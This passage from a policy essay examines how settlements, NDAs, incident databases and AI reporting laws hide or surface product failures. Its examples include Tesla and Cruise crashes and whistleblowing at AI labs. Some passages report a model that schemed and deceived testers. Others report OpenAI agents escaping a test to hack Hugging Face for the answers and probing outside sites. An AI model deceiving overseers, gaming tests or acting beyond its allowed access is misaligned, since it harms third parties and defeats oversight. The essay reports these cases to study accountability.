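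In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026), Tesla argued that disclosing extra data on eight reported crashes would hurt it competitively by revealing what its software can do, what data its cars record and how it investigates incidents. This argument is reasonable for detailed logs, which a rival could study for clues about the design, but much less convincing for a paragraph describing how a car ran a stop sign.

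Tesla weakened the argument in May 2026, when it released the narratives of all 17 crashes it had reported for its robotaxis in Austin, Texas. It had been the only robotaxi operator to withhold such narratives. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes* reports that most of the crashes were not the software's fault. In six, someone else ran into a stationary Tesla. In five, the software drove the car into or scraped a stationary object: a metal chain, a trailer hitch, a utility pole, a curb and a parked tow truck.

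In two other crashes, a Tesla robotaxi got stuck and a remote operator took over. One operator drove over a curb into a metal fence, and the other drove into a construction barricade. Other robotaxi companies can learn from this that remote operators need testing as well as the software, and Tesla does not seem to have given away a trade secret. Secrecy had also hurt Tesla, because for most of a year outsiders could see the number of crashes but not that many were someone else's fault.

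Tesla sometimes publicizes details of a driver-assistance crash. In 2026 a Model 3 hit a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman, and the driver blamed Autopilot. The Next Web reported that a Tesla vice president replied on X that the driver had overridden the system by flooring the accelerator. The NTSB later found the same, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. Tesla was right, but a company that discloses only the facts that help it can leave a misleading record even if every disclosure is true.

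### What the regulator can see

The redactions hide the narratives from the public but not from NHTSA. In its long investigation of Autopilot, the agency reviewed 510 crashes from August 2022 to August 2023, working mainly from Tesla's narratives, with video and data logs for some of the crashes. In December 2023, while the investigation was open, Tesla recalled about two million cars to strengthen the warnings to inattentive drivers. This case gives some support to the view that informing the regulator is enough.

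The regulator still depends on companies to report fully and on time. In August 2025, NHTSA opened an audit (*Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements*, 2025) of more than 120 Tesla reports that had arrived months or more after the crashes. Most were due within one or five days of Tesla learning of the crash. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

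The following month, NHTSA sent Tesla a list of questions, *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025). The agency had heard of customers' claims about possibly unreported crashes in which Autopilot or FSD was on, and it told Tesla to list all such claims, along with any lawsuits and arbitrations, open or closed. If Tesla has quietly settled such a claim without reporting the crash, an honest answer would reveal it. Failing to answer could cost Tesla up to $27,874 a day, with a maximum of about $139 million. No outcome of the audit was public by early December 2026.

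The case of Johna Story, who died after a Tesla using FSD hit her in sun glare, suggests what reporting can achieve after a family settles. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), Tesla reported the November 28, 2023, crash to the agency seven months later, on June 27, 2024. The next day it began developing an update to the software that detects when glare, fog or dust has degraded the cameras' view. The report may have prompted the update, or Tesla may have looked into the crash that month and then both reported it and started the update.

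NHTSA opened its investigation that October because of four reported crashes, including Story's. By March 2026 it had nine. In the crashes it reviewed, FSD had failed to detect poor camera visibility or hadn't warned the driver until just before impact. Tesla judged that the update might have made a difference in three of the nine. Tesla also said that limits in how it labeled its data had kept it from identifying such crashes consistently, and NHTSA thinks Tesla may have under-reported them as a result. At least one of the nine is also on the list of late reports.

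The agency then moved to an engineering analysis of about 3.2 million cars, the last stage before it might seek a recall, and added six more recent crashes for review. Story's daughter settled with Tesla in mid-2026, and on July 2 the agency sent the company another demand. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asked for the software version, video and logs from each crash, and for the miles Tesla's customers had driven with each system. It also asked for every email, meeting note and test result connected with an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us." Tesla began removing radar from its cars in 2021 and now relies on cameras alone, so the document may show what its engineers thought they were giving up.

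A good lawyer for Story's family would have asked for much the same material. The settlement meant no jury would see it, but didn't stop NHTSA from getting it. The public knows the document exists only because the agency published its questions. Tesla can ask NHTSA to keep the answers confidential, and if the agency closes the case without a recall, outsiders may never read them.

Investigations like this are also slow. In a separate inquiry into FSD running red lights and breaking other traffic laws, NHTSA asked Tesla for a timeline of each incident starting 30 seconds before the violation. Electrek (2026) reported in February that Tesla was struggling with the amount of data. Tesla can update its software many times while it prepares an answer.

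### Cruise's incomplete report

A company also writes its own crash reports, and it can leave out the worst part of a crash. On the night of October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. She survived with serious injuries.

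Cruise's first two reports to NHTSA described the collision but not the dragging. Cruise staff played the video for several officials, though some say they never saw the part showing the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it learned of the dragging from another government agency and then had to ask Cruise for the full video. The department suspended Cruise's permits on October 24.

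The facts came out quickly after that. In November Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its cars and explained in its public recall notice that, after some collisions, the software could make a car pull over when it should have stayed where it was. In January 2024 it published an investigation by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm it had hired, that criticized Cruise's leaders for poor judgment and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators. Other robotaxi companies could check how their own cars behaved after a collision and whether those cars could detect a person underneath.

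The woman settled with General Motors for a sum that news outlets put at between $8 million and $12 million. The settlement hid almost no useful safety information, because regulators had already forced disclosure of the facts. The Cruise case is probably the best evidence for the view that mandatory reporting can make private settlements harmless. But reporting worked there only because a video existed and one agency told another about it. If NHTSA had relied on Cruise's written account alone, it would have had an accurate report of only part of the accident.

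Cruise's penalties were small, about $2.1 million in total. It paid $112,500 to California's utilities commission, $1.5 million to NHTSA and a $500,000 criminal fine for the false report. Losing its California permits hurt the company far more, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. But a carmaker that sells driver-assistance software doesn't need such a permit, so fines are most of the deterrent it faces.

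### What reports add to a settled case

Mandatory reports help most with noticing a failure, the first step of safety learning. They bring together similar incidents, which a single lawsuit rarely does. NHTSA, for example, linked Story's death with crashes whose victims may never have hired a lawyer. Reports also remain available after a settlement because the duty to report belongs to the company, and the victim can't bargain it away.

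Mandatory reports are weaker on causes. A MAUDE entry may contain only the manufacturer's statement that it found no defect, and Tesla's public entries usually include nothing about what the car did. Regulators can investigate further, but only in a few cases out of thousands, and they can overlook an important one, as NHTSA did for years with General Motors' ignition switch.

Reports also rarely cover what people inside the company knew. Neither Part 803 nor the Standing General Order would have required General Motors to reveal in a routine report that it had rejected a repair costing less than a dollar per car. Lance Cooper found that in discovery. Such evidence can matter to other companies as well as to a jury, since it shows which warnings a competent engineering team found reasons to dismiss. A regulator can demand this evidence only once it is suspicious enough to open an investigation.

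Neither system covers most chatbots, and neither required a report when Character.AI's users came to harm. Calder would have to tell the FDA about Ruth Doyle's overdose only if its assistant counted as a medical device, and a company can often avoid that classification by presenting its product as general information. In that case, if Doyle settled before suing, the next patient's lawyer would find no public entry about the overdose, not even a redacted one.

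## Whether employees and outside testers can speak

A settlement silences the injured person but not the engineers who know why the product failed, so some people expect insiders to reveal what settlements conceal. Ruth Doyle's settlement doesn't prevent Calder's engineers from explaining that the company's software shortens drug records, but they have probably signed confidentiality agreements of their own.

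Most technology workers sign a nondisclosure agreement (NDA), a contract not to reveal specified information. Some also sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticize the company. This promise can cover even opinions based on public facts.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper, a reporter at Vox, revealed that OpenAI was asking departing employees to promise not to criticize it for the rest of their lives. They also couldn't acknowledge that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the promise, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Piper thought the equity was likely worth millions of dollars, according to the extract that Futurism published.

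Unlike Doyle, who would give up her right to speak for money she doesn't yet have, OpenAI's employees had to give up theirs to keep pay they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, risked nearly $2 million by refusing to sign, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologized the day after Piper's article appeared. He said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he hadn't known its exit papers threatened to. Piper then obtained company documents that contained the threat and Altman's signature, though he may have signed without reading the clause. *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reports that the company could also bar former employees from sales where they could cash out their equity. Fortune (2025) reported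 that twelve former employees had asked that year to support Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. One of them, who had since joined the rival developer Anthropic, accused Altman in a court declaration of deceiving staff about how much he knew.

Within a week, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed, and it released most of them from the promise not to criticize the company, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). Quartz noted that OpenAI did not release people with mutual agreements, in which the company had also promised not to criticize them. Most of these were probably senior people who had negotiated their departures, and they may know the most about safety decisions. The ordinary NDAs also stayed in force, so a former employee who had been released could say that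 OpenAI had rushed a safety test but could not publish the results.

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to stop using non-disparagement agreements to block criticism about risks, to create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and to let employees speak publicly if they protected trade secrets. Their strongest demand was that companies not punish anyone who releases confidential information about a risk after every other route has failed. The signers said ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough because they protect reports of lawbreaking, and many of the risks they feared were not yet regulated.

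Whistleblowers also complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets. They argued that OpenAI's agreements broke federal law by making no exception for reports to the SEC, according to Whistleblower Network News. Senator Chuck Grassley, who had obtained their July 1 letter to the agency, said the agreements appeared to have a "chilling effect" on whistleblowers' right to speak up and collect SEC rewards for tips, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. The complaint alone doesn't establish that OpenAI broke the law, and the SEC doesn't normally comment on complaints.

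That summer, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on the forum LessWrong that the company had never tied non-disparagement terms to vested equity but had routinely included them in severance agreements. He wrote that Anthropic was removing these terms and would not enforce the old ones against anyone who raised a safety concern, though former employees still have to trust the company to keep that promise.

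### Why companies want NDAs

Employers have good reasons to keep some things secret. An engineer who knows how to defeat a model's safeguards has information that criminals would pay for. Researchers also move often between rival laboratories, and California, where many of them work, doesn't let employers forbid such moves. An NDA is one of the few ways a company there can stop a departing researcher from taking its training methods to a competitor.

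The same NDA stops the researcher from telling the new employer which safeguard failed at the old one. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) suggests that companies can describe a risk publicly in general terms, especially if it has already appeared in other models, but should first give the details of a particular weakness to whoever can fix it. A company can share commercial secrets with the government at little risk if the government keeps them secure.

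People deciding whether a model is safe to release need to voice worries that may turn out to be wrong. If any colleague might publish the discussion, they may stop putting their worries in writing, leaving no record for investigators or plaintiffs' lawyers to find later. For a similar reason, aviation protects the names of people who report mistakes. But fear of the employer also keeps people quiet. In 2024, three people described pressure to rush safety tests of OpenAI's GPT-4 Omni model but would talk only anonymously because they feared retaliation, according to a report carried by the Sun Journal.

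These reasons support NDAs with exceptions for safety reports, but they offer little support for non-disparagement agreements, since a company can protect its weights and training methods without forbidding criticism.

### What whistleblower laws protect

SEC Rule 21F-17 overrides some NDAs. It forbids anyone from hindering reports to the SEC about possible securities violations, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule also applies to private companies. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a private energy company, $225,000 because its separation agreements made employees give up whistleblower rewards. But the SEC protects investors, so it can act on a dangerous product only if the company has also misled them. A Calder engineer could report that the company had told investors its assistant made no dosing errors, but the errors alone would not be a securities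 violation.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers the largest AI models. It voids contracts that stop certain employees from reporting a catastrophic danger. Sayidali and colleagues put the threshold at more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The death of one teenager after months of conversation with a chatbot would not meet it. Employees can also report violations of the act itself, such as a company's failure to file a required incident report.

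| Law | Who may report | What they may report | To whom | Whether the public finds out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC Rule 21F-17 | Anyone, including contractors and outside testers | Possible securities violations | The SEC | Usually only if the SEC brings a case |
| California's SB 53 | Employees whose job is to assess or manage critical safety risks | Catastrophic dangers; violations of the act | The state attorney general, federal authorities, or people in the company who can act | Through anonymous yearly summaries, starting in 2027 |
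| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill) | Current and former employees; independent contractors | Violations of federal law involving AI; a poor response to a substantial and specific danger | Congress, the US attorney general, regulators, police, or people in the company who can act | Only if whoever receives the report releases it |
| EU whistleblower directive, applied to the AI Act | Current and former workers, contractors and contractors' staff | Breaches of the AI Act | The company or the authorities; the public in some cases | Sometimes, because the directive can protect a person who goes public |

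The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would do the most for Americans, because it would protect reports of dangers that break no law. Grassley and senators of both parties introduced it in May 2025. It went to a committee the same day and was still there in June 2026, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. That month, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a House discussion draft from Representative Obernolte's office, also has a section on retaliation against whistleblowers. Congress had enacted none of these proposals by late August, when Sayidali and colleagues were urging it to strengthen them.

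The Senate bill has a weakness that could matter in a case like Doyle's. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026), an analysis by two groups that support the bill, points out that the bill protects a report of a danger only if the company failed "to appropriately respond." An engineer would have to prove both that the assistant was dangerous and that Calder had dealt with the danger badly. Calder could point to almost any response, such as small print telling users to consult a doctor. The two groups want Congress to delete the phrase.

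They also want the bill to protect people who go public after other routes fail, or when a danger is serious and imminent. European law already has similar protections. Since August 2, 2026, the whistleblower directive has covered people who report breaches of the AI Act, and it can protect them for going to the press if the authorities don't act in time. Anyone else, including an outside tester, can complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that checks products, but without the directive's protection against retaliation. The European rules apply only to breaches of the law, so they don't cover a danger the AI Act allows.

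For now, an engineer at Calder's California office would have little protection for reporting the shortening step unless the step broke a law. An engineer in New York would have more protection, because that state's law also covers reports of dangers to public health and safety. In either state, Calder's rival would hear of the problem only if an official decided to pass it on.

### What insiders have revealed

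An insider's disclosure can reveal information that a settlement would have kept from the public. In August 2025 Reuters published parts of Meta's internal rules for its chatbots, which allowed them to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was real and said it had removed those passages after Reuters asked about them. Plaintiffs' lawyers look for this kind of document in discovery, and Character.AI's settlements ended the chance of a trial that might have exposed similar ones. Reuters got Meta's rules without a lawsuit, but whoever leaked them probably had no legal protection for doing so.

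In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into or probed outside systems, including American and Australian government websites. On September 29 the *New York Times* reported that executives had earlier dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of model testing so that releases would stay on schedule, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Other developers learned what had happened from the company's disclosures, and employees revealed that people inside had seen it coming. This resembles what Lance Cooper found in General Motors' files, but it came out within weeks of the incidents rather than years. The warnings would have been more useful if they had become public before the incidents.

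Some warnings contain little that another company could act on. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives." His resignation drew enormous attention and helped start a debate about slowing AI development. His warning was a judgment about the whole industry and didn't identify a fault that an engineer could look for.

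In other cases, outsiders can't tell whether a company has punished someone for speaking. OpenAI fired a senior safety executive early in 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a planned product. According to KFGO, the product was AI erotica on ChatGPT, and OpenAI said it had fired her for discriminating against a male colleague, which she called "absolutely false." The Senate bill would make such disputes easier for employees to win, because they would have to show only that a protected report contributed to the firing. Gitau and colleagues would go further and presume retaliation whenever a company acts against an employee within 90 days of a report, unless the company can prove otherwise. Until something like that is law, colleagues who see a firing like this may keep their own concerns to themselves, even if the company did nothing wrong.

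These cases suggest that insiders sometimes reveal what a company knew. But leaks are a poor substitute for discovery, because the leaker chooses what to release and reporters may have no way to see the rest. Small companies also attract less attention, so a newspaper that would put an OpenAI memo on its front page might ignore one from Calder.

### Outside testers

Outside testers don't depend on the company for a salary, but many depend on it for access to its models. Some test models before release under contracts that may limit what they can publish. In January 2025 the research group Epoch AI admitted that OpenAI had paid for its mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath, and that its contract had kept it from disclosing this until about the time OpenAI announced its o3 model's score on the test. Readers had assumed the benchmark was independent. Nothing suggests that the score was false.

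A company can also make testers' unfavorable findings public. In May 2025 Anthropic disclosed that Apollo Research, a testing organization, had advised against releasing an early version of Claude Opus 4 because the model schemed and deceived too often. Other developers could then test their own models for the same behavior. But Anthropic was free to withhold the advice, and a company with more to hide could do so.

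If it did, the testers might have no protection for going to a regulator. The Senate bill covers a company's employees and contractors, but testing organizations often work with AI companies as unpaid partners, and the person who runs the test works for the testing organization. Gitau and colleagues warn that such a person could see a company misreport its results and still not be covered by the bill. They point to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 law on corporate fraud, under which more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases failed, many because the whistleblower worked for a subsidiary instead of the parent company. Gitau and colleagues propose protecting anyone who has access to a private AI system under a written agreement.

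Most outside testers are bound only by the terms of service that every user accepts. Bommasani and colleagues explain that these terms often prohibit what safety researchers have to do, such as trying to make a model produce dangerous answers. A company can close a researcher's account or threaten to sue. When the artist Reid Southen showed that the image generator Midjourney would reproduce frames from films, Midjourney suspended his account. Researchers asked the US Copyright Office to exempt them from the ban on breaking digital locks, but it declined in 2024, partly because their main problem was the companies' control over accounts.

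In March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates called for a safe harbor, a promise by AI companies not to punish research done in good faith. Shayne Longpre and colleagues, who developed the idea, proposed a legal part and a technical part. Under the legal part, a company agrees not to sue researchers. Under the technical part, it agrees not to close their accounts, or lets someone independent review the closures. Companies already make similar promises to people who look for security holes in their software. It is hard to tell a researcher from an attacker who claims to be one, since both may type the same prompts. Rules of engagement can help, such as requiring researchers to report a flaw promptly and not use it against anyone.

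*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) extended the proposal by recommending a standard form for reporting flaws, company programs that accept reports about any kind of harm and not just security, and a coordination center to pass each report to everyone affected by the flaw. Suppose a pharmacist tests Calder's assistant on fifty pairs of drugs with similar names and finds that it confuses six of them. The form would record the software version, the questions and how often each error recurred. The center would send the report to Calder and its rival, which could test its own assistant on the same pairs.

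Outside testing can do better than a lawsuit here, because the rival gets the warning without one of its own users having to overdose first. Bommasani and colleagues note that many flaws carry over from one developer's model to another's. But the pharmacist would have found only the error. The shortening step is inside Calder's software, so finding it would still take an engineer there or someone with the power to demand the records.

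Some outside evaluators may soon see more, because Anthropic promised in September 2026 to give them access from inside the company, and OpenAI said it would do the same. California passed laws that month to certify independent AI evaluators and to require outside child safety audits of companion chatbots, according to Lau and colleagues. An evaluator inside Calder could have found the shortening step before Doyle asked about her blood thinner. Whether the rival heard about it would depend on what Calder's contract or the law allowed the evaluator to publish.

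## Whether AI incident databases and AI reporting laws fill the gap

If Ruth Doyle settles and Calder's engineers keep quiet, the rival that shortens its drug records in the same way could still search a public database of AI failures. But these databases contain little beyond what reporters and plaintiffs have already made public. Europe and some American states have also passed laws that require AI companies to report serious incidents to officials. These reports could contain much more, but so far the officials who receive them have mostly kept them confidential.

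### Where the databases get their entries

The AI Incident Database (AIID) collects events in which an AI system allegedly harmed, or nearly harmed, people, property or the environment. Anyone can submit an event, and the site ranks its most active contributors to encourage more submissions. Editors group the news stories and other reports about an event into a single incident. In October 2025 the database had 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*). It recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024 (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*). At that pace it would have about 1,600 incidents by December 2026.

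The AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) Repository also takes submissions from the public. It includes events that could have caused harm as well as those that did. But it defines an incident as an event that "becomes public," which excludes anything a company has kept quiet.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. It scans reputable news outlets for events, and an AI system summarizes each one and explains why it qualifies. The OECD defines an incident as an event that led to harm, such as an injury, damage to property or a violation of human rights.

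The AI Incident Database allows several classification schemes because reasonable people may classify the same event differently. One scheme sorts incidents by the kind of harm. Another records the system's purpose, the technology it used and the technical fault that made it fail, and marks each label as "known" or "potential." The technical fault would be most useful to an engineer, but it is also the hardest to learn from a news story. Sidhu and colleagues point out that nobody has applied any of these schemes to the whole database.

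A settlement therefore limits the databases too. If Calder pays Doyle before she files a complaint, there will be no court file and probably no news story, so none of the three databases is likely to list her overdose. The confidentiality clause would probably forbid her from submitting it herself. If she sues first, the databases can use her complaint and the news coverage of it to record that an assistant allegedly doubled a patient's dose, but after the settlement nobody outside Calder could add the reason.

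### The Mendoza crash in the OECD's monitor

Genesis Mendoza's family settled with Tesla in September 2026 over his death in a crash, when his car hit a parked fire truck. The OECD's monitor has an entry for the case, *Tesla Settles Fatal Autopilot Crash Lawsuit in California*. It has a three-sentence summary, a paragraph explaining why the crash counts as an incident, some labels and a list of news articles. An engineer at another carmaker trying to prevent the same crash would need answers to at least five questions.

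| Question | What the OECD's entry offers | Where a better answer may be |
|---|---|---|
| Which version of the software was running? | "Autopilot" | Tesla's records |
| What did the car's sensors detect? | A statement that Autopilot "failed to detect a stationary emergency vehicle" | The car's computers, or a collision snapshot if one survives |
| When did the car detect the truck, plan its path and brake? | Nothing | The same data |
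| What warnings did the driver get, and how did he respond? | Nothing | The car's logs |
| What did Tesla change afterwards? | Nothing | Recall notices and Tesla's engineering files |

The entry's only technical statement, that Autopilot failed to detect the fire truck, may be wrong. No court or jury found that it did. In the Key Largo crash, the car detected the parked vehicle and still planned a path straight through it. A carmaker would correct a detection failure by improving the cameras or training the software on more pictures of fire trucks, but neither would fix a car that detects the truck and keeps going.

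The same guess appears in the entry's labels, which list the system's task as "recognition/object detection," so a researcher who used the monitor to count detection failures would probably include this crash. A careful human editor could have added "allegedly" but not the missing data, because the settlement left it with Tesla.

The entry is still useful for finding out whether such crashes happen. A regulator or a rival can learn from it that a car with Autopilot on hit a stationary emergency vehicle and that someone died, and could then look for similar crashes or ask Tesla what it changed. Tesla's December 2023 recall, ten months after the crash, strengthened the driver warnings. An investigator with the car's logs could work out whether the new warnings would have saved Mendoza.

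### Why counts are not rates

The number of incidents in a database depends on how often people use AI, how often it harms them, and how many of those harms become public. Abraham and colleagues warn that nobody can tell from the count alone which of these has changed. Invented figures for Calder show how misleading the count can be.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 2, if Calder settles early |
|---|---|---|---|
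| Questions about doses | 1 million | 4 million | 4 million |
| Overdoses per million questions | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Overdoses | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Share that become public | 20% | 30% | 5% |
| Database entries | 2 | 6 | 1 |

In the second year, the assistant is half as likely to cause an overdose, but the number of database entries triples. If Calder starts paying victims before they sue, entries fall by half instead, even though twice as many people have overdosed. Confidential settlements can therefore make a product's record seem to improve while more people are getting hurt.

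Abraham and colleagues tested the AI Incident Database (AIID) against better data. California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report every collision within ten days and their mileage every year. The researchers compared these collision reports with the AIID's self-driving incidents from January 2019 to February 2025. The AIID had between zero and four new incidents a month, while the state had as many as 22 reported collisions.

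The correlation between the two series was only 0.123, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell in perfect step and 0 that there was no such relationship. News can lag behind events, so the researchers also tried shifting one series by up to six months, but no shift produced a statistically significant correlation.

They also used a set of rules to assign each month to one of six phases, such as "rare occurrence" or "rapid expansion," first from the AIID and then from the state's reports. The two sources gave the same phase in 15.3 percent of months, when chance alone would have produced 9.7 percent. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, rescales this so that 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement:

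κ = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062.

The paper counts 85 months in this period, but the dates it gives span only 74, so the exact figures need some caution. The comparison is also a little unfair to the AIID, because California's reports include minor bumps that no newspaper would cover. A database of news stories could miss all of those and still include every serious crash. Comparing the AIID with only the collisions that injured someone would be a better test. But the general finding is credible, partly because Sean McGregor, who co-wrote the paper, developed the AIID and has little reason to belittle it.

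The researchers also used the mileage reports to calculate a rate. From December 2020 to November 2024, the raw number of incidents was nearly flat, while the number per million miles appeared to fall. Abraham and colleagues interpret this as evidence that more driving, not more dangerous driving, explains the incidents. Their statistics support this only weakly, because a trend at least that strong would appear about 27 percent of the time even if the true rate had not changed.

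The researchers had more success reading the entries than counting them. From the AIID alone, they identified three events that changed how much the cars drove: Waymo's first incident in 2016, Cruise's arrival on California's roads, and Cruise's withdrawal after its robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in 2023. They had already seen the state's data, so this wasn't a blind test, but it suggests that experts can learn from the database if they know the industry well enough to fill in what is missing.

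Other readers may look only at the totals. In 2026 a blog post on the AIID's site described deepfake fraud as "a default business model." Four days later, according to Abraham and colleagues, the *Guardian* ran a headline about fraud on an "industrial scale" and attributed the claim to a "study."

Sidhu and colleagues say it is an open problem whether to count a recurring failure as one incident or many. If a fault in Calder's software gives forty patients a double dose, one database might record one incident and another forty.

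### What the reporting laws require

A reporting law can produce information that no news story contains, because companies must supply it. The European Union's AI Act imposes two reporting duties. Article 73 covers "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, education or some medical devices. Article 55 covers the most powerful general-purpose models, which the Act classes as posing "systemic risk." California's SB 53 and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act cover developers of frontier models, which are trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

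| Law | What a company must report | Deadline | Who receives it | Penalty | Can the public read it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Death or serious harm to health, serious harm to property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for most others | The national market surveillance authority | Each country sets its own | No duty to publish |
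| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incidents, and possible corrections | "Without undue delay" | The EU's AI Office | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover | No duty to publish |
| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | The Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES); in the urgent cases, an authority such as the police | Up to $1 million per violation for large developers | No, apart from yearly summaries |
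| New York's RAISE Act | The same as California | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations | Yearly reports by that office |

Under California's definition, four kinds of event count as a critical safety incident:

- someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and a death or injury results
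- a catastrophic risk causes actual harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and a death or injury results
- a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior

Only the last of these can apply before anyone is hurt. An earlier version of New York's law tied safety incidents to harm on the scale of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage, but legislators replaced it with California's definition. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law with incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

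Article 73 was due to apply from August 2026, but in July the EU published amendments, the Digital Omnibus, that postponed its rules for high-risk systems. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, those rules now start on December 2, 2027, for stand-alone systems and on August 2, 2028, for AI built into regulated products. Until the rules that define a high-risk system apply, Article 73 covers practically nothing.

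The European Commission published draft guidance and a draft reporting form for Article 73 in September 2025, and planned to issue guidance during 2026. The form has fields for the software version, which is missing from the OECD's entry on the Mendoza crash, and for what went wrong and its probable cause. The definitive cause goes in a final report. According to Freshfields, one stated purpose of the reports is to build public trust through transparency, but the Act doesn't require anyone to publish them.

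A California report can be much less detailed. It must give the date, the nature of the incident and whether it was associated with the use of a frontier model, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). That could be enough for an official to learn that something serious had happened, but it would not be enough for an engineer to know how to prevent it.

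### What companies have reported so far

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack when some of them broke out of the test and into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They were trying to steal the test's answers. About 1,200 agents found a message board they could use, and 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local. KQED reported that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing.

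OpenAI lost control of its models, and they attacked another company. Jonathan Snow of Cal OES said at a legislative hearing on August 10 that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, California's AI safety law. Loss of control must be reported only if it causes death or injury, and this incident caused neither. The public learned the details from OpenAI and outside investigators. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that OpenAI then asked the state to strengthen the law. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, said the governor should have signed his earlier, broader bill.

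OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the EU's AI Office. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026), the company did not report another incident that May, in which its agents targeted RubyGems, an online software library. Independent researchers revealed the incident in September and alleged that the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said the agents had used the site for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the allegation.

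Accounts differ on whether OpenAI reported a third incident to the Commission. Also in May, thousands of OpenAI's agents took over a German-language wiki for programmers and left about 18,000 messages on it, according to Deccan Chronicle's *EU Probing OpenAI Agents' Takeover of German Site* (2026). OpenAI's leaders knew for weeks before the public did. When journalists asked about the wiki on September 7, a Commission spokesman said it had received an incident report from OpenAI, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). But Euractiv wrote later that month that OpenAI had not reported the wiki incident. The spokesman may have meant the report on Hugging Face. Outsiders can't check, because the Commission has not published any report. It also hasn't said when OpenAI's report arrived or which article it was filed under, as Hennis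 (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*.

OpenAI may not have had to report the wiki incident, because nobody was hurt and an abandoned wiki full of chatter probably doesn't count as serious property damage. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, a voluntary EU code that OpenAI signed in 2025 sets reporting deadlines, but none for this kind of event. In mid-September, OpenAI revealed more cases and announced its own rules for disclosing such behavior faster.

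California has published nothing about incidents reported under SB 53. Cal OES must send the legislature its first yearly report by January 1, 2027, and as of early December the state's listing, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, did not show it as filed. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a study of how California is carrying out the law, describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for future policy and concludes that the state still needs to make sure companies report enough about serious incidents.

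### Two deaths the laws would mostly miss

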